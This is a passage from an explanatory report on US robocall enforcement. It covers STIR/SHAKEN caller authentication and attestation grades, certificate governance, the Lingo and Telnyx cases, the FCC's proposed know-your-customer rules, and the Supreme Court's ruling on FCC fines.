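The ITG traces only a sample of suspicious calls. By its own account, its few thousand robocall traces a year represent millions or billions of calls. The sample isn't random, because it depends on what phone companies, apps, businesses and police choose to report, and it excludes lawful calls. A change in the traces may therefore reflect a change in what the group looks for. The share of traces that end abroad fell to below 10% in 2025, but that figure also relies on companies' own statements about where they are based.

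A trace also starts only after someone has received a call, and by then the victim may have sent money. It can still prevent later losses if the originating provider closes the caller's account. The ITG is testing a quicker version with several major banks and carriers. They identify calls that spoof a bank's number, trace them, and look for other people the same scammer may have called.

Even a completed trace may not identify the scammer, because the originating provider's customer could be a reseller, a business whose phone system was hacked, or a person using a stolen identity. Investigators must then use their legal powers to find out who was behind the account. The ITG received 330 subpoenas and other investigative demands in 2024, up from 198 the year before. Bercu told Congress that most of the people the ITG's traces uncover are criminals or other malicious actors, often operating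 across borders, and that fines do not deter them. He asked for more criminal prosecutions. SIM boxes, however, usually need someone in the United States to run them, and the police can arrest that person.

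## What does caller authentication prove about a call?

Caller authentication lets a phone company vouch for the number that a call displays. US carriers do this with STIR/SHAKEN, a set of technical standards for internet-based calls. An Internet Engineering Task Force working group developed the STIR protocols for authenticating caller ID. Two telecommunications industry groups, ATIS and the SIP Forum, then wrote SHAKEN, which specifies how carriers use those protocols. The TRACED Act set a deadline of June 30, 2021 for carriers to adopt STIR/SHAKEN in their internet-based networks, with extensions for some carriers.

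### Signing and checking one call

Suppose the bank's real fraud team calls a customer in Ohio. As the FCC describes the system, authentication works like this:

1. The bank's phone company, which is the originating provider, decides how well it knows the bank and the bank's right to use the number. It expresses this as a grade of A, B or C, called an attestation.
2. It creates a small piece of data called a PASSporT, which contains the calling number, the attestation and the company's name. It signs this with a private key, a secret code that no other company should have.
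3. It puts the PASSporT into the message that sets up the call, together with the location of a matching public key.
4. Each intermediate provider passes this information along with the call.
5. The customer's phone company uses the public key to check the signature. If anyone has changed the number or the grade along the way, the check fails.

A digital certificate links the public key to a particular phone company, much as a passport links a photograph to a name. The terminating provider can use the result of the check in the software that blocks or labels its calls.

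A carrier may hire another company to sign its calls. That contractor could once use its own certificate, so the signature might name a company that had never dealt with the caller. TransNexus, which sells signing software, told the FCC that some of these arrangements let callers hide illegal robocalls among the contractor's other traffic. Since September 18, 2025, the FCC has required each carrier that must sign calls to choose its own attestations and use its own certificate.

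### What the grades mean

The standard defines the three attestations as follows:

- A, or full attestation, means that the carrier is responsible for putting the call onto the internet-based phone network, has a direct authenticated relationship with its customer and can identify that customer, and has established a verified association between the customer and the number.
- B, or partial attestation, means that the carrier put the call onto the network and can identify its customer, but has not verified the customer's association with the number.
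- C, or gateway attestation, means that the carrier has no relationship with whoever originated the call, as when a gateway provider receives it from abroad. A carrier may also give a C when it can't meet the conditions for an A or a B.

A call can get a low grade even when its number is genuine. If a clinic rents its number from one company and places its calls through another, the second company may have no record that the number belongs to the clinic. The clinic's calls would then normally get a B.

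The "customer" in these definitions may be a reseller rather than the caller, so an A also doesn't necessarily mean that the provider knows who is calling. USTelecom, the wireless industry association CTIA and Numeracle asked the FCC to define the customer as whoever makes the call. The FCC declined in 2024, saying the change would depart from the standards and could disrupt arrangements those standards allow.

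Carriers also have a lot of freedom to decide what counts as a verified association. The standard leaves this "up to service provider policy" and warns that a carrier's reputation may depend on how rigorous the carrier is. Terminating providers were meant to learn whose signatures to trust and treat calls accordingly. That only works if they track who signs what, and if a carrier with a bad reputation can't start again under a new name.

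### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone using a particular carrier's certificate vouched for the number, and that nobody has altered the signed information since. It does not prove that the carrier checked anything, because a carrier that gives every call an A produces signatures just as valid as those of a carrier that examines each customer's records.

The signature also doesn't prove that the caller is honest. If the scammer rents an Ohio number from a carrier, identifies himself and displays that number, the call correctly gets an A, even if he then claims to be calling from the bank. SIM boxes create a similar problem, since a mobile carrier can know that a number belongs to a SIM card without knowing who is using it. TNS (2026), a company that sells call analytics, estimates that more than 15% of the calls it tagged as spam had links to SIM farms, which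 are large collections of these devices. Any digital signature has this limit, including those that might mark AI-generated content or identify AI agents.

The signature is still useful because investigators can use it to identify the provider that signed the call. According to TransNexus, the Industry Traceback Group found that the originating provider had signed the call in 65% of the group's 2025 traces of suspected illegal calls.

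In other traces, the name in the signature was misleading. About 1,000 calls had an A or B grade from a company further along the path, although only an originating provider may give those grades. Sometimes the company that signed was not in the call's path at all. A small number of carriers signed with revoked certificates. Investigators therefore still have to trace calls hop by hop, though the signature is often a good place to start.

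ZipDX, a conference-calling company that has filed many comments with the FCC, argues that terminating providers should give more weight to who signed a call. They could record how often people want the calls each company signs, and use that record to judge that company's next call. ZipDX told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls in the set ZipDX analysed. If that pattern holds more widely, a terminating provider may learn more from the signer's identity than from the grade.

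### Who issues and revokes certificates

The Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority, an industry-run body under ATIS, sets the policies for the certificates. The Policy Administrator, a company called iconectiv, approves carriers and gives each one a token that entitles it to certificates. Certification Authorities then issue the certificates. These expire, so a carrier has to keep presenting its token to get new ones.

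To get a token, a carrier needs a current revenue form on file with the FCC, a company code and a listing in the Robocall Mitigation Database. It must also have told the FCC that it has implemented STIR/SHAKEN or follows the agency's rules on robocall mitigation. The FCC says none of these requirements involves evaluating whether the carrier is legitimate. An impostor that gets into the database with a stolen identity has already met much of what a token requires.

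According to the Governance Authority (STI-GA) report on 2025, more than 550 carriers joined the system that year, mostly between June and September, as the new rule on certificates approached. The total was over 1,900 by the end of the year. Fees range from $450 for the smallest companies to $97,500 for the largest, so the cost would hardly deter a company that makes money from illegal calls.

Revoking a carrier's token stops it from getting new certificates. In 2025 the Policy Administrator revoked the tokens of 99 carriers that had not paid their fees, and reinstated 40 after they paid. It revoked another 99 for not supplying the revenue data used to calculate fees, and reinstated 20. Only seven carriers faced revocation after the FCC deleted their filings from the Robocall Mitigation Database. The FCC had ordered the removal of more than 2,000 filings in December 2024, but the Governance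 Authority found only 52 possible matches among its members, some of which had other valid filings or quickly filed again.

Carriers have faced light consequences for bad signing by comparison. The Governance Authority told FCC staff that it had never permanently revoked a token on its own initiative except over fees or revenue data. It has revoked tokens after FCC enforcement actions, and it says other carriers corrected their improper attestations after it contacted them or temporarily revoked their tokens. The FCC thinks the authority relies on an overly formal complaints process and may be "too forgiving".

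The Certification Authorities have faced even less discipline. To the FCC's knowledge, the Governance Authority has never suspended or removed one. FCC staff have heard anecdotally that some of them issue a disproportionate number of the certificates behind improper attestations, and the agency has asked for more evidence. It is also concerned that a Certification Authority may be a phone company, or share an owner with one, and so have a reason to issue certificates too freely. The Governance Authority's August 2025 conflict-of-interest policy covers the Policy Administrator's relationships but not this case.

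### How many calls arrive signed

TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* reports that 44.4% of calls that month had a signature when they reached the terminating provider. The figure covers calls received by well over a hundred phone companies using TransNexus products, so it may not represent all US calls. TransNexus reported 38.0% in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* and 44.9% in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from January 2026*.

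In the December figures, carriers gave an A to 30.1% of all calls received, a B to 3.3% and a C to 8.3%. These add up to 41.7%, slightly less than 44.4%, and TransNexus doesn't explain the difference.

TNS reports that in 2025, carriers signed 85% of the traffic between seven of the largest carriers, including AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, but only 17.5% of the traffic between smaller ones. Of the signed calls between the large carriers, 93% had an A-level attestation. A consumer's protection therefore depends a good deal on which companies carry the call.

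The pass rate also varies by type of call. TNS reports that 85% of the large carriers' wireless and traditional landline calls passed the signature check, but only 35% of their internet calls did. For smaller carriers, the figures were 21% and 13%. Internet phone companies are the cheapest for an illegal caller to set up, so coverage is weakest where it would be especially useful.

The share of large carriers' traffic that is signed has nearly stopped growing. It was 85% in 2023, according to GSMA's *TNS 2024 Robocall Investigation Report* (2024), and about 85% in the half-year update from TNS (2026), which put smaller carriers at around 20%.

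### How signatures get lost

Many calls that arrive unsigned were signed when they started. A STIR/SHAKEN signature travels in the setup message of an internet call, and older telephone equipment uses signalling that can't carry it. If the bank's call passes over even one older link, it loses its signature.

Later carriers can't recover it. The first intermediate provider that receives an unsigned call on an internet-based network must sign it, but the new signature contains no information about the bank. Because that provider didn't originate the call, it can't properly give an A or a B.

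Small carriers don't always control whether their calls keep their signatures. A company may have an internet-based network and still lose signatures because the carriers it connects with exchange calls over older links. Two trade groups, INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), told the FCC that the lack of internet-based connections between carriers was the main thing undermining STIR/SHAKEN. They also see it as a competition problem, since the largest carriers can pass signatures to each other while smaller ones can't offer their customers the same protection.

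Some signatures may be lost deliberately. TransNexus suspects that certain carriers sign their calls, as the rules require, and then route them over older links to "launder" their identity. The FCC shares the concern. We can't tell from low coverage alone how common this is, because an honest carrier looking for a cheap route would lose signatures in the same way.

Carriers broadly agree that the older links are a problem, but they differ on the remedy. TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy* summarises what 13 organisations and individuals told the FCC in 2025, and eight of them raised the problem. The Voice on the Net Coalition wanted every carrier to move to internet technology by the end of 2028 or two years after new rules take effect, whichever is later. The FCC has separately proposed ways to authenticate calls on older networks. This would help before the equipment is replaced,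 but it would require spending on technology that carriers are trying to retire.

### An A on a scam call

TransNexus found that in September 2025, the ten carriers with the highest proportions of robocalls among their signed calls gave an A-level attestation to 89.4% of the calls they signed. This figure, the most widely quoted on abuse, was 88.1% in December and 87.7% in January.

These percentages show that an A is a poor way to pick out trustworthy carriers. Roughly 70% of all signed calls in TransNexus' December data had an A, so the ten carriers with the most robocalls gave A grades more often than carriers in general. The percentages don't show that nine in ten illegal calls get an undeserved A, because they cover all the calls that the ten carriers signed, not just robocalls. Some of the robocalls may also have been lawful, such as appointment reminders, and some of the A grades may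 have been correct.

Calls that display numbers the caller had no right to use are better evidence, since an A on such a call is wrong by definition. The American Bankers Association and other groups told the FCC about 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or a B. Some of the Bs may have been accurate, because a carrier that gives a B claims to know its customer but not that the customer has a right to the number.

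TNS found in mid-2026 that 17% of confirmed spoofed calls had an A, the top grade. The Industry Traceback Group's 2025 review found about 75 traces in which a spoofed number had an A, and about 45 in which such a call came from a hacked calling platform. Those counts are small beside the thousands of traces the group opens each year. Numeracle told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls have an A. Although Numeracle's figure and the group's come from different samples, together they suggest that many illegal callers get an A by using numbers they have rented.

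Carriers sometimes give an A to calls from numbers that nobody could legitimately call from, such as numbers that have never been assigned. These errors should be easy to prevent. TNS told the FCC that in the first half of 2025, certain large carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while other carriers gave one to 57%. A year later, TNS reported that about 1.6% of invalid numbers got an A. That may be a real improvement, but the two reports may have counted different groups of calls.

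A carrier has an incentive to grade calls too generously, because it earns money from call volume and a higher grade may lead the terminating provider's software to treat its customers' calls as more trustworthy. Some carriers have accepted a customer's promise to use only its own numbers, as Lingo Telecom did before it signed robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice. ZipDX says carriers also sometimes grade too low, because they expect calls with a C to attract less scrutiny.

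Unreliable attestation grades hurt honest callers, because terminating providers use the grades to help decide which calls to block or label as spam. Convo, which provides video relay calls for deaf people, told the FCC that its users' calls may get a C and that carriers might block them or mark them as spam as a result.

### The FCC's second assessment

The TRACED Act requires the FCC to assess STIR/SHAKEN every three years. The FCC's first report, in 2022, found the system effective at authenticating caller ID information, according to TransNexus' *FCC sends STIR/SHAKEN report to U.S. Congress*. The FCC also said that some carriers might be applying the standards inconsistently or incorrectly.

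The second report, in 2025, acknowledged the problem of improper attestation. According to the FCC, it found that trust can break down when carriers don't follow the system consistently, and that improper grades can make call blocking and labelling less accurate. The report also found that STIR/SHAKEN supports traceback and supplies information to call-blocking software.

INCOMPAS and CCA had asked the FCC to assess the system's real-world effects as well as its technical performance. If scammers switch from spoofed numbers to rented ones, people could get as many scam calls as before even though STIR/SHAKEN authenticates every number correctly.

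### The May 2026 proposals

In May 2026 the FCC proposed to write the definitions of A, B and C into its own rules and to specify what a carrier must do before giving each grade. To claim that it knows its customer, a carrier would have to satisfy the KYC rule, or the KYUP rule if the customer is another phone company. To claim that the customer is associated with a number, the carrier could rely on having assigned the number itself, or accept a "delegate certificate", which the company that assigned the number issues as proof of the right to use it.

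Delegate certificates would help phone resellers whose users get their numbers from the reseller but place calls through another company's network. The FCC is still asking whether ordinary businesses, such as the clinic with the rented number, should also be able to use them. A customer's general promise to use only its own numbers would no longer be enough for an A-level attestation.

The proposals would also prohibit carriers from deliberately grading a call too high or too low, selling better grades, or using grades to reward or punish customers. Resellers and others that serve callers directly would have to decide the attestation grade for those callers' calls. The decision would then rest with the company most likely to know the caller, but some of those companies are small resellers that illegal callers already use.

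The FCC says in one passage that the "primary cause" of so many wrong grades is a lack of specific rules, and in another that the "main driver" is the presence of bad carriers. Clearer rules would help carriers that are confused about the standard. Dishonest carriers will probably ignore them, though the rules would make it easier for the FCC to prove a violation. The agency relies more on stricter entry and removal to deal with dishonest carriers. The Governance Authority would have to investigate carriers before giving them tokens, receive information from the Industry Traceback Group, and act on evidence of misuse without waiting for a formal complaint.

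The FCC's *Enhancing STIR-SHAKEN to Combat Illegal Robocalls* (2026) describes a plan to deal with missing signatures. It would prohibit carriers from routing calls in order to strip their signatures and require them to block unsigned internet calls. Every intermediate provider would also have to sign any unsigned call that reaches it over an older link. That last requirement could sharply raise the share of calls that are signed without recovering the original signature's information about the caller. A rise from 44% to 90% would then overstate the improvement.

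The agency also asks whether carriers should be barred from blocking A-graded calls or labelling them as spam, if the new rules made the grade reliable enough. This would protect honest businesses from mistaken labels, but it would make an undeserved A much more useful to scammers. A separate proposal from the FCC (2025) would require phone companies that show subscribers an A-level indication to show a verified caller name too. The person answering would then have some indication of who was calling, as well as knowing that a carrier had vouched for the number.

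The FCC does not appear to have adopted any of the May 2026 proposals by early December. In July, the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) still described them as proposals. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reported that the agency voted on robocall measures on November 19, but these concerned which companies can get US phone numbers directly. Existing rules already require carriers to follow the attestation standard, so the FCC can act against a carrier for improper grades without waiting for the proposed rules.

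## How do regulators punish carriers that serve illegal callers?

The FCC has two main punishments for a carrier that serves illegal callers. It can fine the carrier or remove it from the Robocall Mitigation Database, after which other US carriers must stop taking its calls.

A fine starts with a notice of apparent liability, in which the FCC describes the alleged violation and proposes an amount. The company has 30 days to pay or send a written defence. The FCC can then drop the case, settle it through a consent decree, or issue a forfeiture order, its final decision that the company owes a penalty.

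### A cloned voice in New Hampshire

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in which a voice that sounded like President Biden's told them to save their votes for November. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who had nothing to do with the calls.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had arranged the calls. He paid a magician $150 to make the recording, reportedly with software from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company. Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting Corporation to send the message, and it used another calling firm, Life Corporation. Life Corporation bought its phone service from Lingo Telecom, the originating provider.

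Lingo gave the calls an A, the top caller ID grade, although Kramer had no right to the number they displayed. Commsrisk's *US Experience Proves You Cannot Authenticate Calls Without Authenticating Customers First* quotes the FCC's account of why. Life Corporation had certified that it would identify its own customers and that it had checked their right to the numbers they used. Lingo had also researched Life Corporation and had 16 years of records of its traffic. Lingo took no further steps to check Life Corporation's customers.

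The parties in the chain faced very different consequences. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. New Hampshire also prosecuted him for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025. The state's attorney general ordered Life Corporation to stop violating election law. ElevenLabs suspended the account of the person who made the recording.

The FCC penalized the caller and the carrier but not ElevenLabs. In February 2024 the agency ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, so callers generally need consent to use them. The ruling restricts people who place calls but does not require companies that sell voice software to find out what their customers do with the recordings. ElevenLabs closed the account under its own policies.

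The FCC proposed a $2 million fine against Lingo and settled for $1 million in August 2024. It alleged that Lingo had failed to use reasonable "know your customer" (KYC) procedures and so had put incorrect grades on spoofed calls. The charge did not cover the fake voice or the misleading message. Lingo admitted no violation and said after the settlement that it still believed it had followed the rules.

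The consent decree also told Lingo what to collect from its customers:

- the legal name of the business and where it was formed, with records to confirm both
- recent proof of good standing in that place
- a federal employer number or business registration number, if it has one
- a physical address and an active phone number, again with records
- the type of goods or services it offers, with evidence such as a website or storefront
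- the name of a person authorised to act for it

The settlement's list is quite specific, and the FCC later used it as a model for its proposed rules. But the list bound only Lingo, and other carriers had no assurance that copying it would satisfy the FCC. A telecommunications lawyer quoted by Commsrisk complained that the settlement gave other carriers little guidance on avoiding similar penalties, which is only partly fair.

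These checks also probably wouldn't have stopped the calls. Life Corporation was a real business with a long history, and could presumably have supplied every document on the list. Lingo needed to know about Kramer, who was two companies further away. The settlement dealt with this partly by limiting A grades to calls from numbers Lingo had itself supplied to the caller. Under that rule, Kramer's calls would have received a lower grade, but they could still have gone through.

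### Telnyx and the "Fraud Prevention Team"

Overnight on February 6–7, 2024, sixteen days after the Biden calls, more than a dozen FCC staff and some of their relatives received recorded calls from a fictitious FCC "Fraud Prevention Team". The recordings used recipients' first names. Commsrisk's *‘Wrongful’ Proposed $4.5mn Robocall Fine Slammed by Telnyx CEO* reports that one person reached a live caller, who told them to pay $1,000 in Google gift cards to avoid jail.

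The calls came from two accounts at Telnyx, which sells internet calling and other communications services. The FCC called them the "MarioCop" accounts after the account holders' email addresses, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FCC Proposes $4.5 Million Fine Against Telnyx LLC for Alleged Robocall Violations* (2025). In a brief to the Supreme Court, Telnyx (2026) says it blocked both accounts within 17 hours of the first call, then reported the incident to the FCC. The agency issued subpoenas but never identified who opened either account.

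In February 2025 the FCC proposed to fine Telnyx $4,492,500, or $2,500 for each of 1,797 calls. The FCC said Telnyx had apparently failed to verify a customer's identity before letting that customer place calls.

Telnyx replied that it had not skipped any check that the KYC rule named, and that it already had the "effective measures" the rule requires. In its formal response, Telnyx argued that the FCC was rewriting the rule to impose strict liability, so that a carrier would be at fault whenever a bad customer got through. The company also pointed out that when the FCC adopted the rule in 2020, it said it did not expect perfection.

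This defence is partly persuasive. The 2020 standard tolerates illegal traffic if the amount is not significant, and 1,797 calls is not many for a large calling platform. The FCC had also refused in 2023 to adopt strict liability. Commsrisk, which is very critical of the FCC, adds that a company in Telnyx's position can't tell whether its checks are stricter or weaker than its rivals'. If they are stricter, it loses customers and the same calls start on another network.

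Other parts of the defence are weaker. Telnyx says that 99.8% of its customers have never been implicated in a robocall investigation by the FCC or the Industry Traceback Group. But the group traces only a small sample of suspicious calls, so a customer could place many illegal ones without being implicated. Telnyx also argues that the caller was trying to get it into trouble, since no sensible scammer would target the FCC. That may be true, but as TCPAWorld's *What Even Is KYC?* points out, the caller would still have found and exploited a weakness in Telnyx's checks.

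The FCC had not decided the case by February 2026, a year after it proposed the fine, and it does not appear to have announced a decision since. Telnyx told the Supreme Court that it had already lost many customers and substantial revenue because of the accusation. The Industry Traceback Group suspended Telnyx immediately, and i3Forum, another industry association, also suspended the company's membership. Telnyx said in its brief that it returned to the traceback group "about a year later", but Communications Daily's *Telnyx* (2025) reported the return in April 2025, about ten weeks after the notice.

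The FCC also listed Telnyx among "bad actors" in a December 2025 order on phone numbers, and declined the company's request to remove the description. The order (FCC, 2025) required all internet phone companies that get US numbers directly to make certifications about their compliance with robocall rules. According to Telnyx, companies must certify that no agency has ever investigated them for breaking any law or rule. If the FCC applies the requirement that way, an unresolved accusation could threaten a company's supply of phone numbers.

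### The KYC proposal of April 2026

On April 30, 2026, the FCC proposed to replace much of the general KYC rule with specific requirements. Its model was banking. US banks must collect a customer's name, address, date of birth and identification number, verify them, and keep the information for five years after the account closes. The FCC asked for comment on these requirements for originating providers:

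| | Every new or renewing customer | High-volume customers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Name, physical address, government-issued identification number, and another phone number | What the calls are for, and the internet address they will come from |
| Proof | Supporting records, such as a copy of a government ID | Company formation records, proof of good standing, outside records of the address, confirmation that the phone number is active, and signs of a real business |

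The carrier would keep these records for four years after the customer leaves. The FCC chose that period to match the four years it has to bring a case over spoofing or intentional violations of the robocall law.

The agency also listed warning signs that should lead a carrier to look more closely, including a company with a virtual office or residential address, a new website or email address, and payment in cryptocurrency. Some of these might have applied to MarioCop. Telnyx accepted Bitcoin, which its chief executive defended as normal for a technology company.

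A carrier might also have to verify a customer again after the account opens, for example if a supposedly American company starts sending calls from a foreign internet address or a dormant account suddenly places thousands of calls. The FCC asked whether annual checks would be better. They are simpler to administer, but an illegal caller can open, use and abandon an account well within a year.

The proposed base fine is $2,500 per illegal call, the same rate as in the Telnyx case. The FCC considered a fine per customer but objected that it would be the same however many calls the customer made. At the per-call rate, a carrier would face a base fine of $2.5 billion if the Ohio scammer placed a million calls through it. Few carriers that serve scammers could pay even a small part of that, so above some level a larger fine makes little difference to them. It matters more to a solvent company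 that makes an honest mistake about one busy customer.

The proposal also addresses Telnyx's main legal argument, which was that the duty to know one's customers was only part of a general duty to take effective measures. The FCC's notice treats knowing customers and exercising due diligence as separate obligations, and a carrier that fails either one breaks the rule. A company could therefore owe a fine for inadequate identity checks even if its software caught the illegal calls within hours.

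Carriers asked for a safe harbour, and the FCC asked whether one should protect a carrier that follows baseline guidance, hires an accredited company to verify customers, or uses an effective AI system to detect bad ones. The agency rejected a proposal from the Cloud Communications Alliance, a trade group, to let carriers rely on checks that another company had already done. The FCC thought this would create a loophole, and the New Hampshire case supports that view, since Lingo had relied on Life Corporation's word.

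Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes to Clarify and Expand Know-Your-Customer Obligations for Voice Providers* says the FCC's proposal doesn't define a high-volume customer, so a carrier could classify a customer in good faith and face a large fine if the FCC later disagrees. It adds that the proposal leaves unclear what a carrier should do about someone who has only one phone number, and that a store of government ID numbers, kept for years, would be a valuable target for thieves. The law firm recommends a safe harbour for carriers that apply reasonable checks in good faith, and an exemption from penalties for isolated paperwork errors.

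### The KYUP proposal of May 2026

Identity checks on callers achieve little if a dishonest originating provider deliberately does them badly. In May 2026, the FCC therefore proposed stricter "know your upstream provider" (KYUP) rules, which concern the companies that send calls to a carrier.

The proposal would break a carrier's duty into five tasks: collecting information about each company that sends it calls, reviewing how well that company complies with FCC rules, verifying the information, monitoring the company's traffic, and responding to signs of trouble. The FCC argued that all its other measures rely on carriers to carry them out.

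Focusing on carriers makes more sense if a few of them carry most of the illegal calls. ZipDX linked 80% of the illegal calls it analysed to 25 carriers, a number equal to about 0.2% of the filings in the Robocall Mitigation Database. If ZipDX's calls are typical, refusing traffic from a few dozen companies could prevent more illegal calls than collecting ID from millions of ordinary customers. But the figure comes from one company's sample, and the worst carriers may change from year to year.

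As of early December 2026, the FCC does not appear to have adopted either proposal, but it has adopted narrower measures. Besides the December 2025 order on phone numbers, it voted in November 2026 to bar several Chinese telecommunications companies from getting US numbers directly, as Phillips reported. Fines for bad database filings took effect in February 2026. Mondaq's *FCC Round Up for January 2026* (2026) lists base fines of $10,000 for false or inaccurate information and $1,000 for failing to update a filing within 10 days of a change. These fines can accumulate daily up to a legal maximum.

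### Can the FCC fine a company without a jury?

While the FCC was trying to increase fines, carriers were challenging its power to impose them. The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees a jury in many civil cases. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court therefore held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose penalties for securities fraud through in-house proceedings. FCC commissioner Nathan Simington cited that decision when he voted against the proposed Telnyx fine.

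The challenge that reached the Supreme Court concerned fines for mishandling customers' location data, not robocalls. In 2024 the FCC fined T-Mobile about $80 million, AT&T $57 million, Verizon $47 million and Sprint $12 million. The carriers paid and appealed. One appeals court cancelled AT&T's fine because no jury had heard the case, while two others upheld the rest.

On June 4, 2026, in the Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T, Inc* (2026), the justices ruled 8–1 for the FCC. Their reasoning was less helpful to the agency than the result. As Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains, the Court held that the FCC doesn't need a jury because its forfeiture orders do not bind anyone to pay. A company that receives one can choose between two courses:

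1. It can pay, then ask a federal appeals court to review the order. No jury is involved, and the court largely defers to the FCC's findings of fact.
2. It can refuse to pay and wait. The Justice Department then has five years to sue, and must prove the case from the beginning, to a jury if the company wants one. The FCC's findings carry no weight.

While the company waits, it owes no interest and faces no penalty for refusing to pay. The FCC cannot hold the unpaid fine against it in other proceedings. The company may still suffer in other ways, but the Court was not persuaded by the carriers' argument that defying a regulator and living under an accusation were harmful enough to force them to pay.

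According to the Congressional Research Service, more companies may now refuse to pay fines, although trials are expensive and some companies will prefer to protect their reputations. Collecting an unpaid fine also depends on the Justice Department, which has other priorities and may decline to sue. FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Opinion on FCC Penalties Elevates the Importance of DOJ's Enforcement* notes that the department had issued no formal policy on these cases after the ruling.

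The ruling did not return the money that carriers had already paid. Justice Clarence Thomas, the lone dissenter, agreed with the majority about the Seventh Amendment but would have returned the money because the carriers had honestly believed they had to pay. By September, the carriers were trying to recover about $200 million and the FCC was opposing a refund for AT&T, according to *FCC Not Interested in $57 Million Refund for AT&T* (Neenan, 2026).

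The ruling rejected the constitutional argument in Telnyx's brief but left the company in a better position than before. If the FCC confirms the fine, Telnyx can refuse to pay and make the Justice Department prove to a jury that the company's checks were not "effective". That would be hard under a rule that doesn't specify any checks. Proving that a carrier never obtained a required document would be much easier, so the April proposal may help the government win trials as much as it helps guide carriers.

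### How much of the money arrives

Even before the ruling, the FCC collected very little from illegal callers. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the agency had imposed $208.4 million in robocall fines since 2015 and collected $6,790, or about 0.003 percent. The figure is old and mostly concerns callers, who are harder to find than carriers. Lingo, an established company that wanted to stay in business, agreed to pay half of what the FCC had proposed.

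A fine deters a carrier only to the extent that the carrier expects to pay it. As an invented example, suppose a carrier can earn $100,000 by serving scammers, and the FCC fines one in 20 such carriers $4.5 million each. If every fined carrier paid, the expected cost would be $225,000 and the business would not be worthwhile. If only one fined carrier in 50 paid, the expected cost would fall to $4,500. In this example, a higher rate per call wouldn't make up for the failure to collect, because even a tenfold increase in the fine would raise the expected cost only to $45,000, and a small carrier would be even less able to pay.

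### Removal from the database

Removal avoids the problem of collection because it doesn't depend on the company cooperating or having any money. It takes effect across the whole market within days.

The FCC also has less to prove, since it usually bases a removal on a deficient filing. *FCC Boots Call Provider From US Networks Over Robocalls* (Law360) reports that the agency cut off a Denver company because the company never resolved the FCC's concerns about its plans for stopping illegal calls. *FCC Bans Mexico IP Phone after Robocall Violations* (D'Attaray, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FCC banned Mexico IP Phone, which had used deceptive methods to break robocall rules.

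This approach lets the FCC remove companies in large numbers. In August 2025 it removed 185 companies from the database, and later that month it removed more than 1,200 others. It had never fined nearly that many carriers. But these totals are a poor measure of how many illegal calls the removals stopped, because the FCC acted mainly on defects in the companies' filings, and some of the companies may have been inactive or simply careless.

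Exclusion works only if other carriers refuse the excluded company's calls, and fines help to enforce this. Roth Jackson's *FCC Proposes $4.5 Million Fine Against Gateway Provider* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the FCC proposed fining a US company for carrying scam calls from a foreign provider that was not registered in the database. A gateway provider with equipment and honest customers in the United States has more to lose than the foreign company, and the FCC can reach it. The threat of a fine therefore makes exclusion more credible, even though fines rarely work against the excluded companies themselves.

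The jury cases did not settle whether removal is fair. A carrier can insist that the government prove its case in court before the carrier has to pay even a small fine. Removal can destroy the carrier's whole business, yet the carrier may get only two 14-day periods to respond to the FCC. The Seventh Amendment probably offers little help, because the Court in *Jarkesy* gave most weight to the remedy being a money penalty, and removal does not take any money.

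### Starting again under another name

A removed company needs the FCC's permission to come back, but someone who runs one of the shell companies found in call traces can instead form a new company and submit a new filing for a $100 fee.

The database could make it harder for removed owners to return if the FCC checked filings before accepting them. Companies have to name the people who control them, so the agency could look for owners it has removed before. An owner who expects this check can list a relative or a stolen identity. The February 2026 fine of $10,000 for false information applies to such a filing, but a shell company can ignore it, just as it can ignore a $4.5 million fine. The FCC has been considering further changes to the database, and 49 attorneys general have sent it suggestions, according to Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database*.

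Fines and removal therefore affect different kinds of company. Telnyx lost customers because of an accusation, before the FCC had reached a decision, and a company like Lingo will pay to end a dispute with its regulator. A fine has almost no effect on a company that exists only to carry illegal calls, while removal costs it whatever it would have earned before it next changed its name.

The FCC can't remove every offender, because cutting off a large platform would also cut off its honest customers. The agency has to rely on fines, settlements and concern for reputation to discipline large companies. It can remove small ones, but it has to act quickly and recognise the same people when they return.

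## Did the carrier duties reduce illegal calls, and what did they cost honest callers?

Americans received about as many robocalls in 2025 as in the years when the duties were taking effect. The call-blocking company YouMail estimated the total at 52.8 billion in 2024 and 52.5 billion in 2025. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* reports that the annual figure stayed between roughly 50 and 55 billion for five years. But the estimates include lawful calls, such as appointment reminders and school closure notices, so illegal calls may have fallen or risen while the total stayed flat.

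### Scam and telemarketing calls

*Ringing in Our Fears 2025* (Murray, Tracy and Mela, 2025), a report for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, used YouMail's breakdown of robocalls by type to track scam and telemarketing calls. These calls rose from an average of 2.14 billion a month in 2024 to 2.56 billion in the first nine months of 2025, slightly above the average for 2019, the year Congress passed the TRACED Act. The total number of robocalls barely changed, so other kinds must have become less common.

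This category is closer to illegal calls, but it can include lawful ones. A company may lawfully play a recorded sales message to someone who has agreed to it in writing, and an outsider can't easily tell who has agreed. Officials sometimes overlook this difference. The New Hampshire Attorney General's *Attorney General Formella Pushes Federal Government to Further Crackdown on Illegal Robocalls* (2026) puts "scam robocalls and texts" at 29.6 billion in 2025. That is about 2.5 billion a month, close to YouMail's rate for scam and telemarketing calls together, so the figure probably includes some lawful sales calls.

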